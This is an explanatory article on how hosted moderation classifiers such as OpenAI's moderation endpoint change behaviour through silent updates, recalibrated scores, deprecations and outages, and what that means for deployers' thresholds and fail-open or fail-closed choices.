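# Silent updates, deprecations and outages of hosted guardrail services

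## How a product comes to depend on a hosted guardrail

A hosted guardrail service is a safety classifier that one company runs and other companies call over the network. A chatbot, a tutoring app or a forum sends it text or an image, and the service returns an estimate of whether the content is hateful, sexual, violent or harmful in some other way. The deployer is the organisation whose product calls the service. The product's safeguard stack is all the checks it applies to prompts and outputs.

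Hosted guardrails are attractive because they are quick to add and cheap. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails*, an engineer's opinion piece on tianpan.co, compares a six-month detour to build the classifiers in-house with a five-minute vendor integration, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. But part of the product's behaviour then runs on another company's servers. That company can retrain the classifier, change its settings, withdraw it or suffer a fault, and any of these can alter what the product blocks even if the deployer's code doesn't change.

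### The path of one message

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a guardrail alongside Bedrock, its service for running language models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical path for a user's question, such as one typed into a shop's chat assistant. The guardrail first checks the question against all of the deployer's policies in parallel. If the question breaks one, the user gets a refusal that the deployer wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards whatever the language model has produced. If the question passes, the guardrail checks the model's answer too, then returns it unchanged, replaces it with the prepared refusal, or masks sensitive details in it.

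Other providers divide the work differently. OpenAI can return moderation results for the prompt and the answer in the same response as the answer, but the model generates normally whatever the results are, so only the deployer's code can block anything. If the product streams its answers as the model writes them, the scores arrive after the full text, when the user may already have read it. The request-level guardrails described in *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a guide from the French AI developer Mistral, check only inputs.

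### What the service returns

The service usually replies with a set of scores, which are numbers a classifier returns for each harm category, usually between 0 and 1. The sample reply in OpenAI's *Create moderation* covers thirteen categories: violence gets 0.99999, harassment 0.82, and advice on illegal acts 0.03. It also includes a true-or-false flag for each category and one for the whole item. According to Microsoft's *QuickStart*, Azure AI Content Safety instead grades text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence as 0 (safe), 2 (low), 4 (medium) or 6 (high), or on a finer scale from 0 to 7 if the deployer asks for it.

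To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score or severity level at or above which the product blocks content. A deployer who relies on the provider's flags accepts the provider's threshold. Mistral picks its defaults by performance on an internal test set and lets deployers substitute their own. Many deployers also set their own thresholds for scores from other providers. In a trial on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, Google's Perspective API scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which reports the trial, counted new content as offensive from a toxicity score of 0.60 upwards and used a higher cut-off for the content that members viewed. One score can therefore feed several thresholds, all of which depend on the same classifier.

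A guardrail can also report what it finds without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists this mode, which is useful for trying out a configuration before enforcing it.

### The blocking rule

For a single harm category, the arrangement reduces to one rule. Write s_v(x) for the score that version v of the classifier gives to a request x, and t for the threshold. The product blocks x in two cases:

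- the service answers, and s_v(x) ≥ t;
- the service does not answer, and the product fails closed.

Otherwise x goes through. If there are several categories, each has its own threshold, and a hit in any one of them blocks x. The same rule applies to the output check, with the model's answer in place of x.

A product fails closed if it refuses content when the guardrail does not answer, and fails open if it lets the content through unchecked. Both ideas come from computer security. The US standards agency NIST defines *fail secure* in its glossary as a failure that leaves the system's secure state intact. MITRE, the US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, lists "failing open" as a weakness because a system that drops to a less secure state gives its administrators a false sense of security.

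Four things therefore determine what a product blocks: the model version v, the threshold t, whether the service answers, and the failure rule. Three of them are unusually easy to see in a request to Mistral, where one field names the moderation model, another holds a threshold for each category, and a third, "block_on_error", makes the system refuse the request if the moderation check fails. Whether the service answered is visible only in the reply. A request that breaks a policy returns error 403 with the offending scores, while a request refused because the check failed returns a different error and no scores.

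A product that fails closed, blocking requests when its guardrail is down, can't be more available than the guardrail, so a guardrail that is up 99.9% of the time takes the product down for almost nine hours a year. If the product fails open, requests go through unchecked during a fault. The blog post at tianpan.co recommends deciding check by check, such as failing open for a filter that strips personal details from text but failing closed for a jailbreak detector (one that catches attempts to talk a model out of its rules) in front of an assistant that can issue refunds. This seems sensible, although it is one engineer's view. The same post claims that most teams learn whether their product fails open or closed during an incident, since the setting is often one line of configuration or a software library's default.

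### One threshold, two verdicts

In an invented example, a football forum blocks messages that score 0.60 or more for violence, and a member writes, "We're going to slaughter you lot on Saturday." In March the classifier scores this 0.52 and the message appears. In April the provider installs a new version, which scores it 0.64, and the forum blocks it. The forum has changed neither its code nor its threshold. The new classifier isn't necessarily worse, since it may still score every real threat far above the banter. If its scores are just higher overall, a threshold of 0.72 would let the message through again, but the forum would have to know that the scores had shifted.

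Engineers described this problem before hosted guardrails for language models existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warned that a model fed by another model's output adapts to that output's errors, so a "silent update" that corrects them can harm the downstream system. It added that a manually set threshold may be invalid once the model has trained on new data. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem when the model belonged to another company. The researchers repeatedly sent 331 images to a commercial image-labelling service and recorded 1,054 substantial changes in its confidence scores. A deployer whose code accepted the label "dog" at a confidence above 0.7 could not request the version for which it had chosen that threshold. Providers have since begun to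 offer dated versions, so this limitation is now less of a problem.

A fixed threshold can flag a very different share of prompts after the model behind it is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for a related kind of guardrail, a small classifier (a "probe") that reads the internal activations of a language model. They set each threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated one without changing the probe or threshold. In 11 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or at least halved. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the one test where the share at least halved, the share of harmful prompts flagged also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

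The standard quality measure, AUROC, barely changed, moving by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but prompts that scored just below the threshold are now above it. Shire and Kim studied probes they had built themselves, where the model underneath changed. In a hosted service the classifier itself changes, so their percentages do not carry over. But the same arithmetic applies, so a provider can truthfully report that a new version is at least as accurate as the old one while a deployer's block rate jumps.

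### The kinds of event

Each kind of event acts on a different part of the rule, and most of them produce no error.

| Event | What changes | Does the deployer see an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update | The model version v | No |
| Changed default or threshold | t, and sometimes v | No |
| Deprecation | Nothing yet | No, though usually a notice |
| Shutdown | The service stops answering for that model | Yes, on every call |
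| Outage | The service stops answering, wholly or in part | Yes, if the code looks for it |
| Normal answer, wrong score | None of the four parts | No |

A silent update is a change to a service's model, threshold or default that the provider does not specifically tell deployers about. Providers often give general warnings. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and cautions that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibrating. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails automatically and advises deployers to keep testing. Neither warning includes dates for the updates.

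A changed default affects only deployers who left the setting alone, which is easy to do without noticing. For instance, naming a moderation model is optional in Mistral's guardrail requests, so a deployer who doesn't name one gets whichever model is the default at the time.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* defines a model as deprecated once the company announces its withdrawal. The model remains accessible until the shutdown date. A deployer who misses the notice will face an outage from that date until somebody edits the code. If the provider instead points the old name at a newer model, calls will keep working, but v will be updated.

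A guardrail check can fail without a full outage. A service can refuse calls because the deployer has sent too many. OpenAI's *omni-moderation*, the reference page for its current moderation model, lists a limit of 250 requests a minute for accounts on the free tier. A successful response can also contain a failed check. When OpenAI moderates an answer in the same call that generates it, the answer can arrive intact with an error object in place of the scores. Code that looks only for a flag will then let the answer through, which is failing open, whether or not anyone chose that behavior. Sample code can encourage developers to treat a missing result as safe. The C# example in Microsoft's quickstart stops if the whole call fails, but if one category is missing from the reply, it prints a severity of 0, the value for safe.

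The failure in the last row of the table is the hardest to catch because the service responds on time and in the right format, but with a number that is wrong for the purpose. A fault at the provider can cause this, and so can a misunderstanding of the score. For example, several of OpenAI's categories, including hate, work only on text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in those categories without having been assessed for them. A classifier may also have learned to flag different things from those the deployer prohibits. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) addresses this mismatch by estimating, from the classifier's internal state, how likely each verdict is to contradict the deployer's policy. A variant that used only the decision score caught fewer of the violations that the classifier had missed, and hosted services generally return only a score.

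### Aliases, snapshots and the case for updating

Deployers can get some control over v through the model name they put in the request. An alias is a name, often ending in "latest", that the provider can point at a different model. A snapshot is a dated or numbered name meant to keep referring to one fixed model. OpenAI lists one of each for its current moderation model, omni-moderation-latest and omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent. Its guides use the alias in their examples. The alias also appears in the "model" field of the sample reply in OpenAI's reference, so a deployer who logs replies like that one has no record of which snapshot produced a score.

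A snapshot works only until the provider shuts it down, as users of OpenAI's older text-moderation models found in 2025. Sculley and colleagues recommended frozen versions as a defence against silent updates, but noted that these go stale. People coin new slurs and euphemisms, and attackers look for phrasings that get through. AWS gives new attack methods as one of its reasons for updating. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that in an archive of online comments, the overall mix of language changed too little over time to trigger a general alarm, but comments involving identity-related harm changed enough to trigger a narrower one. The classifier's estimated risk of missing toxic comments also rose slightly.

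Classifiers also ship with faults that only an update can repair. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they blocked some speech about social groups too often and hate aimed at those groups too rarely. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one remedy. The company filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with demographic groups to make hateful examples and with objects, such as a black blanket, to make harmless ones. Adding 69,000 of these sentences to the training data raised an earlier model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. A deployer who had pinned the version without this data to keep its behavior stable would also have kept its bias.

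Language coverage is the other large gain. The model that OpenAI released in 2024 improved accuracy across forty languages, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* adds that its scores were calibrated to reflect how likely content is to match each category. Calibration makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also means that a threshold of 0.60 carried over from the previous model may not block the same content.

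## OpenAI replaces its moderation model, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI has changed the model behind its moderation endpoint twice since the start of 2024. In January 2024 it moved both of its aliases to a new model the day it announced it, which could change a product's verdicts without any change to the product's code. In September it released omni-moderation, which has calibrated scores, and let developers switch on their own until it shut down the older models on 27 October 2025. The shutdown broke any code that still used an old name, and developers who moved to the recommended replacement got scores on a different scale.

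### What "latest" and "stable" promised

Before omni-moderation, a developer could name one of two aliases, text-moderation-latest or text-moderation-stable. *Moderations*, part of the manual of Portkey, a company that routes calls to AI providers, preserves OpenAI's wording from that period. OpenAI upgraded "latest" automatically and used it for requests that named no model. The "stable" alias could also move to a new version, but OpenAI promised advance notice before any update and cautioned that accuracy might be slightly lower.

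On 25 January 2024 OpenAI switched both of its moderation aliases, "latest" and "stable", to a new model, text-moderation-007. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) called it the company's most robust moderation model so far and said the aliases already pointed to it. The same post gave users of the unpinned GPT-3.5 Turbo alias, a chat model, two weeks' notice of their switch, but mentioned no notice period for "stable". OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists changes to its API, has an entry for that day that covers the embedding models and a chat model but not the moderation model.

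According to OpenAI's *text-moderation* model page, the "stable" and "latest" aliases both still pointed to text-moderation-007 when OpenAI retired it. A deployer who had picked "stable" to keep the classifier constant was therefore using the same classifier as everybody on "latest".

Users soon noticed that the scores had changed. On OpenAI's developer forum, one complained that a sentence was scoring far too low. Another replied that the new model scaled its scores differently, and posted an abusive text that had scored 0.9997 for violence and 0.995 for threatening harassment. When the same user presented abusive text as a quotation from a prosecutor's filing, it scored only 0.375 for threatening harassment, but OpenAI still flagged it. A deployer with its own threshold of 0.5 for that category would have let it through. The rescaling was these users' interpretation, and OpenAI's announcement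 did not mention it.

### What omni-moderation changed

OpenAI released omni-moderation on 26 September 2024. It is based on GPT-4o and accepts both text and images, whereas the text-moderation models accepted only text. It can assess images in six categories: violence, graphic violence, self-harm, self-harm intent, self-harm instructions and sexual content. Hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors remained text-only categories.

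The new model also added two categories that work only on text. "Illicit" covers advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and OpenAI gives the example "how to shoplift". "Illicit/violent" covers the same content when the wrongdoing involves violence. The additions raised the total from eleven categories to thirteen, so a deployer that blocks whatever OpenAI flags began to block a kind of content it had never screened for.

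The largest gains were in languages other than English. OpenAI compared omni-moderation with text-moderation-007 in 40 languages and reported a 42% improvement on its internal multilingual test. Scores improved in 98% of the languages, or all but one. For languages with little training data, such as Khmer, the gain was 70%, and the result for Telugu was 6.4 times as good as before. In ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese and English, the new model did better than the old one did in English.

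These figures are based on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, against recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags, as the threshold changes. Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on how the model ranks the examples, so OpenAI's results do not show whether a fixed threshold would now block more or fewer messages.

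OpenAI has since published text-only results for each category. AUPRC ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for illicit and 0.725 for illicit/violent. These tests date from the release and do not cover newer datasets. AUPRC also depends on the share of harmful examples in the test data, so differences in that share may explain part of the gap between two categories.

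Portkey's *Benchmarking the new moderation model from OpenAI* found that omni-moderation had excellent recall but possibly a higher rate of false positives. The benchmark comes from a vendor, the same routing company that had kept the old reference text, but it fits what some developers saw when they switched.

### Calls that named no model

The model name is optional in a moderation request. After the launch, OpenAI's reference gave omni-moderation as the default, but a developer found that a request with no model name returned the same scores as text-moderation-stable, which were very different from omni-moderation's. The results appear in a reply to *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, the forum version of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had meanwhile removed both text-moderation aliases from the reference, so developers reading it had no reason to suspect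 that an older model was scoring their requests.

These requests also returned no scores for the two illicit categories, and OpenAI's Python library filled the gap with a null value. If a deployer's Python code compares that null with a threshold, the program stops with an error, which somebody will probably notice. In JavaScript, comparing a missing score with 0.5 gives "false", so the text passes the check.

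*Choose the latest Moderation model*, another post on the forum, shows that the choice of model changed the result for the prompt "Which artist could help with a murder?" When the developer named no model, the API used text-moderation-007, which flagged nothing and gave its highest score, 0.066, for violence. When the developer named omni-moderation-latest, the API flagged the prompt for violence (0.400), illicit (0.452) and illicit/violent (0.418).

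One prompt cannot show which model is more accurate, and a crime novelist looking for a cover illustrator might ask the same question. But the developer thought a moderation check should catch the prompt, and whether it did depended on one optional field. All three scores are below 0.5, so a deployer that blocks at 0.5 in every category would have let the prompt through under both models, even though OpenAI's own flags changed from allow to block.

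A developer could have discovered the mismatch from the reply's "model" field, which contained "text-moderation-007". In omni-moderation's replies, that field may just repeat the alias, although OpenAI's sample reply at launch showed a numbered version, "omni-moderation-001".

Keeping the older model as the default had some merit. OpenAI described its changes to the API as backwards compatible, and switching every request that didn't name a model to omni-moderation on launch day would have changed the scores for developers who had set thresholds for the older model. The mistake was in the API reference, which stated that the switch had already happened.

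### One text, two sets of scores

The developer who found the mismatch also published both models' full scores for one text, which was evidently violent and hateful. The last column here adds the verdict each category would produce with a threshold of 0.5.

| Category | No model named | Omni-moderation | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.462 | 0.893 | Allow, then block |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.688 | 0.920 | Block in both |
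| Hate | 0.697 | 0.880 | Block in both |
| Hate/threatening | 0.796 | 0.921 | Block in both |
| Illicit | No score | 0.945 | Block (new category) |
| Illicit/violent | No score | 0.794 | Block (new category) |
| Self-harm | 0.00006 | 0.0047 | Allow in both |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.00003 | 0.0046 | Allow in both |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.000002 | 0.0004 | Allow in both |
| Sexual | 0.0008 | 0.0028 | Allow in both |
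| Sexual/minors | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | Allow in both |
| Violence | 0.891 | 0.944 | Block in both |
| Violence/graphic | 0.464 | 0.176 | Allow in both |

Suppose a homework site blocks text only for harassment, at a threshold of 0.5. The text scores 0.462 under the old model, so the site allows it, but 0.893 under omni-moderation, so the site blocks it. Now suppose a forum for a war game allows insults and threats as part of the game but blocks graphic violence at a threshold of 0.4. The text's graphic violence score is 0.464 under the old model, so the forum blocks it, but 0.176 under omni-moderation, so the forum allows it.

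The same update has opposite effects on the two sites. To keep its old verdict on this text, the homework site would need a higher threshold and the forum would need a lower one, so no single correction would work for both. The verdict would not have changed for a product that applies a threshold of 0.5 to every category, because the scores for hate, violence and both kinds of threat are above 0.5 in each column. The risk is greatest for deployers who tuned their thresholds category by category.

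The three self-harm scores stayed close to zero but rose by factors of roughly 80 to 220. A cautious deployer that had set its self-harm threshold at 0.001 because the older model's scores were so low would start blocking this text as self-harm.

### What a calibrated score means

Much of this movement was deliberate. For the older models, OpenAI warned that scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", in documentation quoted in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a question on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI. A score of 0.8 meant that the model was more confident than at 0.6, but not that four in five such texts broke the rules. Omni-moderation's scores are meant to be probabilities. If the model is calibrated, then among all the texts that it scores at 0.8 for harassment, about 80% really do violate the harassment policy. In symbols, with s_v(x) again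 the score from version v for a text x:

P(x violates the policy, given that s_v(x) = p) = p

With calibrated scores, a deployer can choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is. If a text has probability p of being a violation, the expected loss is (1 − p)a from blocking it and pb from allowing it, where a is the loss from wrongly blocking a harmless text and b is the loss from letting a violation through. Blocking is the better choice when p is at least a/(a + b). A deployer who thinks a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore set the threshold at 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

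That formula does not depend on the particular model, so if two models are both calibrated, 0.2 means the same thing in each. This is the argument for OpenAI's statement to developers at launch that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" with the next.

But an update can change the verdicts even if a threshold keeps its meaning. In an invented batch of 1,000 messages, 100 break the rules. One model scores 250 messages at 0.4, including all 100 violations, and the other 750 at 0. It is perfectly calibrated, because 100 is 40% of 250. A better model, also calibrated, scores 100 messages at 0.9, and 90 of those are violations. It scores the remaining 900, which contain the other ten violations, at about 0.011.

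With a threshold of 0.5, the weaker model blocks nothing and the better one blocks 100 messages (10%). With a threshold of 0.3, the weaker model blocks 250 (25%) and the better one still blocks 100. The same update can therefore raise one deployer's block rate and lower another's, even though both models are calibrated. The deployer gets better decisions on average, but users whose messages used to go through will still contact its support desk.

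Calibration also holds only for the mix of content it was checked on. In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer building a support bot in Brazil describes a customer who wrote, in Portuguese, that the time clock had failed to register some employees. The verb for clocking in can also mean "beat", and OpenAI flagged the message with a violence score of 0.356. If that score is calibrated, about 36% of messages that receive it are violent and the rest are harmless, so one false alarm is not evidence of a fault. But a company that runs time clocks will see this verb often, and almost never in its violent sense. Far fewer than 36% of such messages would be violent there, so the score would be badly calibrated for that company even if it were right for OpenAI's users as a whole.

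The example also shows that OpenAI's violence flag can be triggered by a score well below 0.5. A deployer that replaces OpenAI's flags with a uniform threshold of 0.5, expecting the same results, will block less than before.

### Do thresholds carry over?

OpenAI's claim about future models never covered the move from text-moderation to omni-moderation, since the older scores were not probabilities. Developers who kept their old thresholds could get very different results. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork described a service that checked a few thousand items a day with custom thresholds. It averaged around 10 positive results a day under text-moderation-latest, but got about 1,000 in tests of omni-moderation. Raising the thresholds did not fix the problem, and the post does not establish why. The code may still have been reading OpenAI's true-or-false flags,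 which custom thresholds do not affect. The new illicit categories may also have produced some of the positives.

A more careful comparison suggests that most of the difficulty comes from the thresholds. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested both OpenAI models on texts about 34 identity groups that were written by language models and labelled by people as hateful or not. The researchers tried every useful threshold for each detector and kept the one with the highest F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The two models tied at an F1 of 0.838 with these thresholds. Omni-moderation had slightly higher recall, 0.854 against 0.848, and slightly lower precision, 0.823 against 0.844.

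The tie depended on choosing a new threshold. Omni-moderation's F1 peaked at one threshold and fell on either side of it, whereas several open-source detectors kept nearly the same F1 over a wide range. Becker and colleagues attribute this to omni-moderation giving more texts mid-scale scores, where a small change in threshold changes many verdicts. On this kind of content, a deployer who moved to the newer model and recalibrated would have kept about the same accuracy, while one who kept an old threshold might have lost some. This comparison of the two OpenAI models covers only hate speech in machine-written text, so it does not contradict OpenAI's results for other languages.

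Recalibrating on a single overall measure can leave a detector wrongly flagging text about particular groups. At the thresholds that gave the best F1 across the whole collection, every detector but one wrongly flagged many harmless sentences about gay people, including plainly affectionate ones. The researchers attributed this to their thresholds because the problem did not appear in the results of the original study they were replicating. Deployers would do well to check new thresholds separately for each group.

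Omni-moderation has no successor, so nobody outside OpenAI has had two calibrated models with which to test the company's claim, made more than two years ago, that thresholds will carry over from one to the next. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that the Moderation API's model was omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and the changelog shows no newer general-purpose moderation model up to 24 November 2026. The one addition, on 16 November, was omni-moderation-csam-latest, which helps approved organisations prioritise images of possible child sexual abuse for human review.

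OpenAI's moderation guide still warns that rules relying on its scores may need recalibration. This warning predates the calibrated scores. It appeared in nearly the same words when the documentation's sample reply came from text-moderation-001, so OpenAI may simply have left it in place when the model changed. The warning is compatible with the claim that thresholds work "very similarly", since they can do so and still need some adjustment. It is safer to plan by the warning, because the invented batch of messages shows how far block rates can move even when the claim about calibration is true, and OpenAI is not obliged to keep the same definition of harassment in its next model.

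### The shutdown of October 2025

On 28 April 2025 OpenAI announced that it was deprecating text-moderation-007, text-moderation-stable and text-moderation-latest, and that omni-moderation would replace all three. The old models stopped working on 27 October. OpenAI promises on its deprecations page that it will always notify affected customers by email as well as in its documentation. The changelog has no entry for either date, though it refers readers to the deprecations page for upcoming shutdowns.

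OpenAI withdrew the old aliases, which made calls to them fail visibly. If it had repeated its January 2024 approach and pointed them at the new model, calls would have kept working, but every deployer using those aliases would have moved to the new scale overnight, with the effects seen in the homework site and the war-game forum. Withdrawal was probably better for a deployer who was paying attention, because it gave a date by which to test new thresholds. It was worse for a product that fails open and does not watch for errors, since that product would have carried on with no moderation.

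The notice lists three model names but does not cover requests that don't specify a model. Those requests had been going to text-moderation-007, and after its removal they presumably went to omni-moderation, the only general model left. If so, a deployer who had never set the model field got the new scores and the two new categories on a date OpenAI did not specify. The field is still optional, and its description in OpenAI's Python reference does not state a default.

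Both models were available between September 2024 and October 2025, so a deployer could score the same messages with each and use the comparison to pick new thresholds. After the older model was shut down, a deployer could make this comparison only with saved scores from that model. The thirteen-month overlap was generous, but it helped only deployers who knew they were using the older model.

Many deployers had never chosen text-moderation-latest themselves. Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java, used it by default, as the developer habuma noted in a GitHub issue requesting omni-moderation instead. In an application built on such a framework, the model's name may appear only in a dependency. If OpenAI emails the account holder about text-moderation-latest, a search of the application's own files may therefore find nothing.

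An integration for Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, still needed fixing after the shutdown. On 4 December 2025, 38 days after the old models stopped working, a contributor opened an issue on the project's site and posted a patch that switched the module to omni-moderation. The patch was 439 bytes, and the contributor reported that it worked on a site that relied on OpenAI's text moderation. It could be this small because the old and new models share an endpoint and most of a reply format. Calls would work after the patch, so a site with its own thresholds could easily miss that the new scores are on a different scale.

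### Which names still work

According to OpenAI's model page, the alias omni-moderation-latest points to the snapshot omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so both names will give the same model until OpenAI releases a successor.

Ready-made software tends to use the alias. *OpenAI Moderation*, the manual page for a wrapper published by mozilla.ai, lists omni-moderation-latest as the default. Becker and colleagues pinned the snapshot in their code, as researchers should if they want their results to be repeatable. The same reasoning applies to a company that has tuned its thresholds.

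OpenAI's API reference no longer reliably shows which moderation models work. In early December 2026 the reference, *Moderations*, listed four values for a general moderation model: the omni-moderation alias and snapshot, text-moderation-latest, and text-moderation-stable. OpenAI had shut down the two text-moderation models more than thirteen months earlier.

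## Outages and wrong scores at OpenAI and Cloudflare

A deployer that specifies a current model can still lose its moderation check when the service has a fault. OpenAI has reported such faults since 2022, lasting from 20 minutes to 36 hours. In nearly all of them, some calls returned errors. In September 2023, however, the service kept responding but returned wrong scores, which a product's error handling can't catch.

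### The record since 2022

OpenAI announces faults on a public status page. Its notice *Elevated errors on Image and Moderation APIs* (2022) covers an incident on 23 November 2022, and a second notice with the same title followed nine days later. Two later notices, *High error rate for Dall-e & Moderation API* (2024) and *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025), describe similar faults. DALL·E is OpenAI's image generator.

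Other notices cover only moderation. OpenAI posted *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest* (2025) at 21:13 UTC on 6 June, almost an hour after the errors had ended. In April 2026, OpenAI fixed errors and slow replies in its Moderation API by adding capacity. The times of that incident come from *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), a page by Pingoru, a company that archives other companies' status notices. Pingoru's *API Error Rates* (2026) and *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) record several wider failures that included moderation. Another version of *OpenAI API Outage History* gives fuller timings.

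Durations in the table run from when the errors began, if OpenAI gave that time, and otherwise from its first update, so some incidents may have begun earlier.

| Date (UTC) | Duration | Fault | Also affected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Nov 2022 | 49 min | Errors | Image generation | OpenAI |
| 2 Dec 2022 | 3 h 47 min | Errors | Image generation | OpenAI |
| 19–20 Sept 2023 | Uncertain | Wrong scores | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
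| Sept 2024 | Unknown | 500 and 429 errors | None named | Forum users |
| 20 Dec 2024 | 20 min | Errors | Image generation | OpenAI |
| 9 Apr 2025 | 49 min | Errors | Image generation | OpenAI |
| 6 June 2025 | 1 h 30 min | Errors | None named | OpenAI |
| 1–2 Nov 2025 | 36 h 20 min | Errors | None named | OpenAI |
| 5 Mar 2026 | 25 min | Errors | Much of the API | Pingoru |
| 23 Apr 2026 | 1 h 13 min | Errors, slow replies | None named | Pingoru |
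| 23 July 2026 | 6 h 42 min | Errors | API, ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI |
| 25 July 2026 | 21 min | Errors | API, ChatGPT, Codex | Pingoru |
| 17 Sept 2026 | 1 h 30 min | Errors | Much of the API | Pingoru |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Not given | Errors | API, ChatGPT, Codex | Pingoru |

The September 2024 entry comes from a forum thread, *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors*, where developers described two kinds of failure as OpenAI launched omni-moderation. Calls to the new model returned error 500, which indicates a server failure. Calls to the older text model returned error 429, which means too many requests, although the developer who reported it saw no reason for it.

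One developer found that a call failed with an access key tied to a particular project but worked with a key from the account's default project. The same text sent on the same day could therefore have failed for one deployer and worked for another. A second developer listed the new model's limits as 500 requests and 20,000 tokens (units of text) a minute for accounts up to the fourth tier, and advised counting each image as 4,800 tokens, which would let a deployer check only four images a minute.

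Complaints about 429 errors continued after the launch. A thread on OpenAI's forum about omni-moderation returning 429 "even on first request" was still active in September 2026.

### Thirty-six hours of errors

The longest incident in the table lasted 36 hours and 20 minutes, from 2 a.m. California time on Saturday 1 November 2025 to 1:20 p.m. on Sunday. The duration includes the extra hour from the clocks going back overnight. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) classes the incident as a partial outage and gives neither a cause nor the share of calls that failed.

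OpenAI had shut down its text-moderation models five days earlier, so the errors a deployer saw that weekend could have come from either the shutdown or this fault. Every call to a retired model name fails, whereas this fault raised the error rate without stopping the service. The notice does not link the two events.

The effect on a product depended on whether it allowed content when a check failed (failing open) or blocked it (failing closed). Suppose a forum sends 10,000 messages for checking over the weekend and 5% of the calls fail. The forum would publish 500 unchecked messages if it fails open, or refuse those 500, most of them probably harmless, if it fails closed.

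Retrying helps with this kind of fault. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 5%, three attempts leave about one message in 10,000 without a score (10,000 × 0.05³). Real errors tend to cluster, so the gain would be smaller. The forum's log can still show which calls failed, so a moderator can recheck those messages on Monday.

### A day of wrong scores

In September 2023 OpenAI's moderation service responded to calls normally but returned incorrect scores. OpenAI's *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023) lists both the API and ChatGPT as affected. OpenAI rolled the service back to "a previous working version" and reported the scores correct again at 11:00 a.m. Pacific time on 20 September. The rollback suggests that a new version had caused the fault, though OpenAI did not confirm this.

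It is unclear how long the fault lasted. In its first update, timestamped 3:30 a.m. on 19 September, OpenAI wrote that the fault began "around 3pm" the same day, almost twelve hours later. The scores were wrong for about 20 hours if the fault began at 3 p.m. and the timestamp is wrong, or for about 32 hours if OpenAI meant 3 a.m.

Unlike an outage, a wrong score does not trigger the product's failure rule. Even a deployer that had chosen to fail closed would have had no protection in September 2023, because its code would have detected no failure.

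The precautions that work in an outage don't help against wrong scores either. No error triggers a retry, and a retry would probably return another wrong score. A product with a backup classifier from another company would not have switched to it.

Wrong scores are also harder to clean up after than an outage. The invented forum would need to recheck 500 messages after its outage, but a weekend of wrong scores would make all 10,000 verdicts suspect, because nothing in the log separates the bad ones from the good. The forum would have to rescore every message from the affected period, assuming it had kept the text, and OpenAI's notice leaves the start of that period uncertain by twelve hours. The notice also omits which categories were wrong and whether the scores were too high or too low, so a deployer could not tell whether to look for abuse that had got through or harmless messages that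 had been removed.

Faults of this kind also make up a small share of serious incidents at Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in the company's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the severe incidents it analysed in depth, 14.5% involved calls that succeeded technically but returned an invalid result. Malfunctioning content filters, which let harmful content through or blocked valid prompts or answers, accounted for 3.8%. These are proportions of incidents at one company, so they do not show how likely any particular hosted guardrail is to go wrong.

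The study also helps to explain why such faults can last. Its sample monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. Such a monitor could catch an outage like the one in November 2025 if enough calls failed, but it would not detect a service that answers every call with a wrong number. Chen and colleagues found that users often identified and reported invalid results. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of all incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers also took longer to deal with the incidents that people reported.

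Part of that gap exists because the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Monitoring has presumably improved since early 2024. But counting failed calls can't detect a wrong score, because that requires some knowledge of the right one.

### When image generation fails at the same time

Four of the notices in the table, two from 2022 and one each from 2024 and 2025, name only image generation and moderation. OpenAI gave no cause for any of them. The two services may share servers, or OpenAI's image generator may depend on a moderation check and fail closed, stopping when the check is unavailable.

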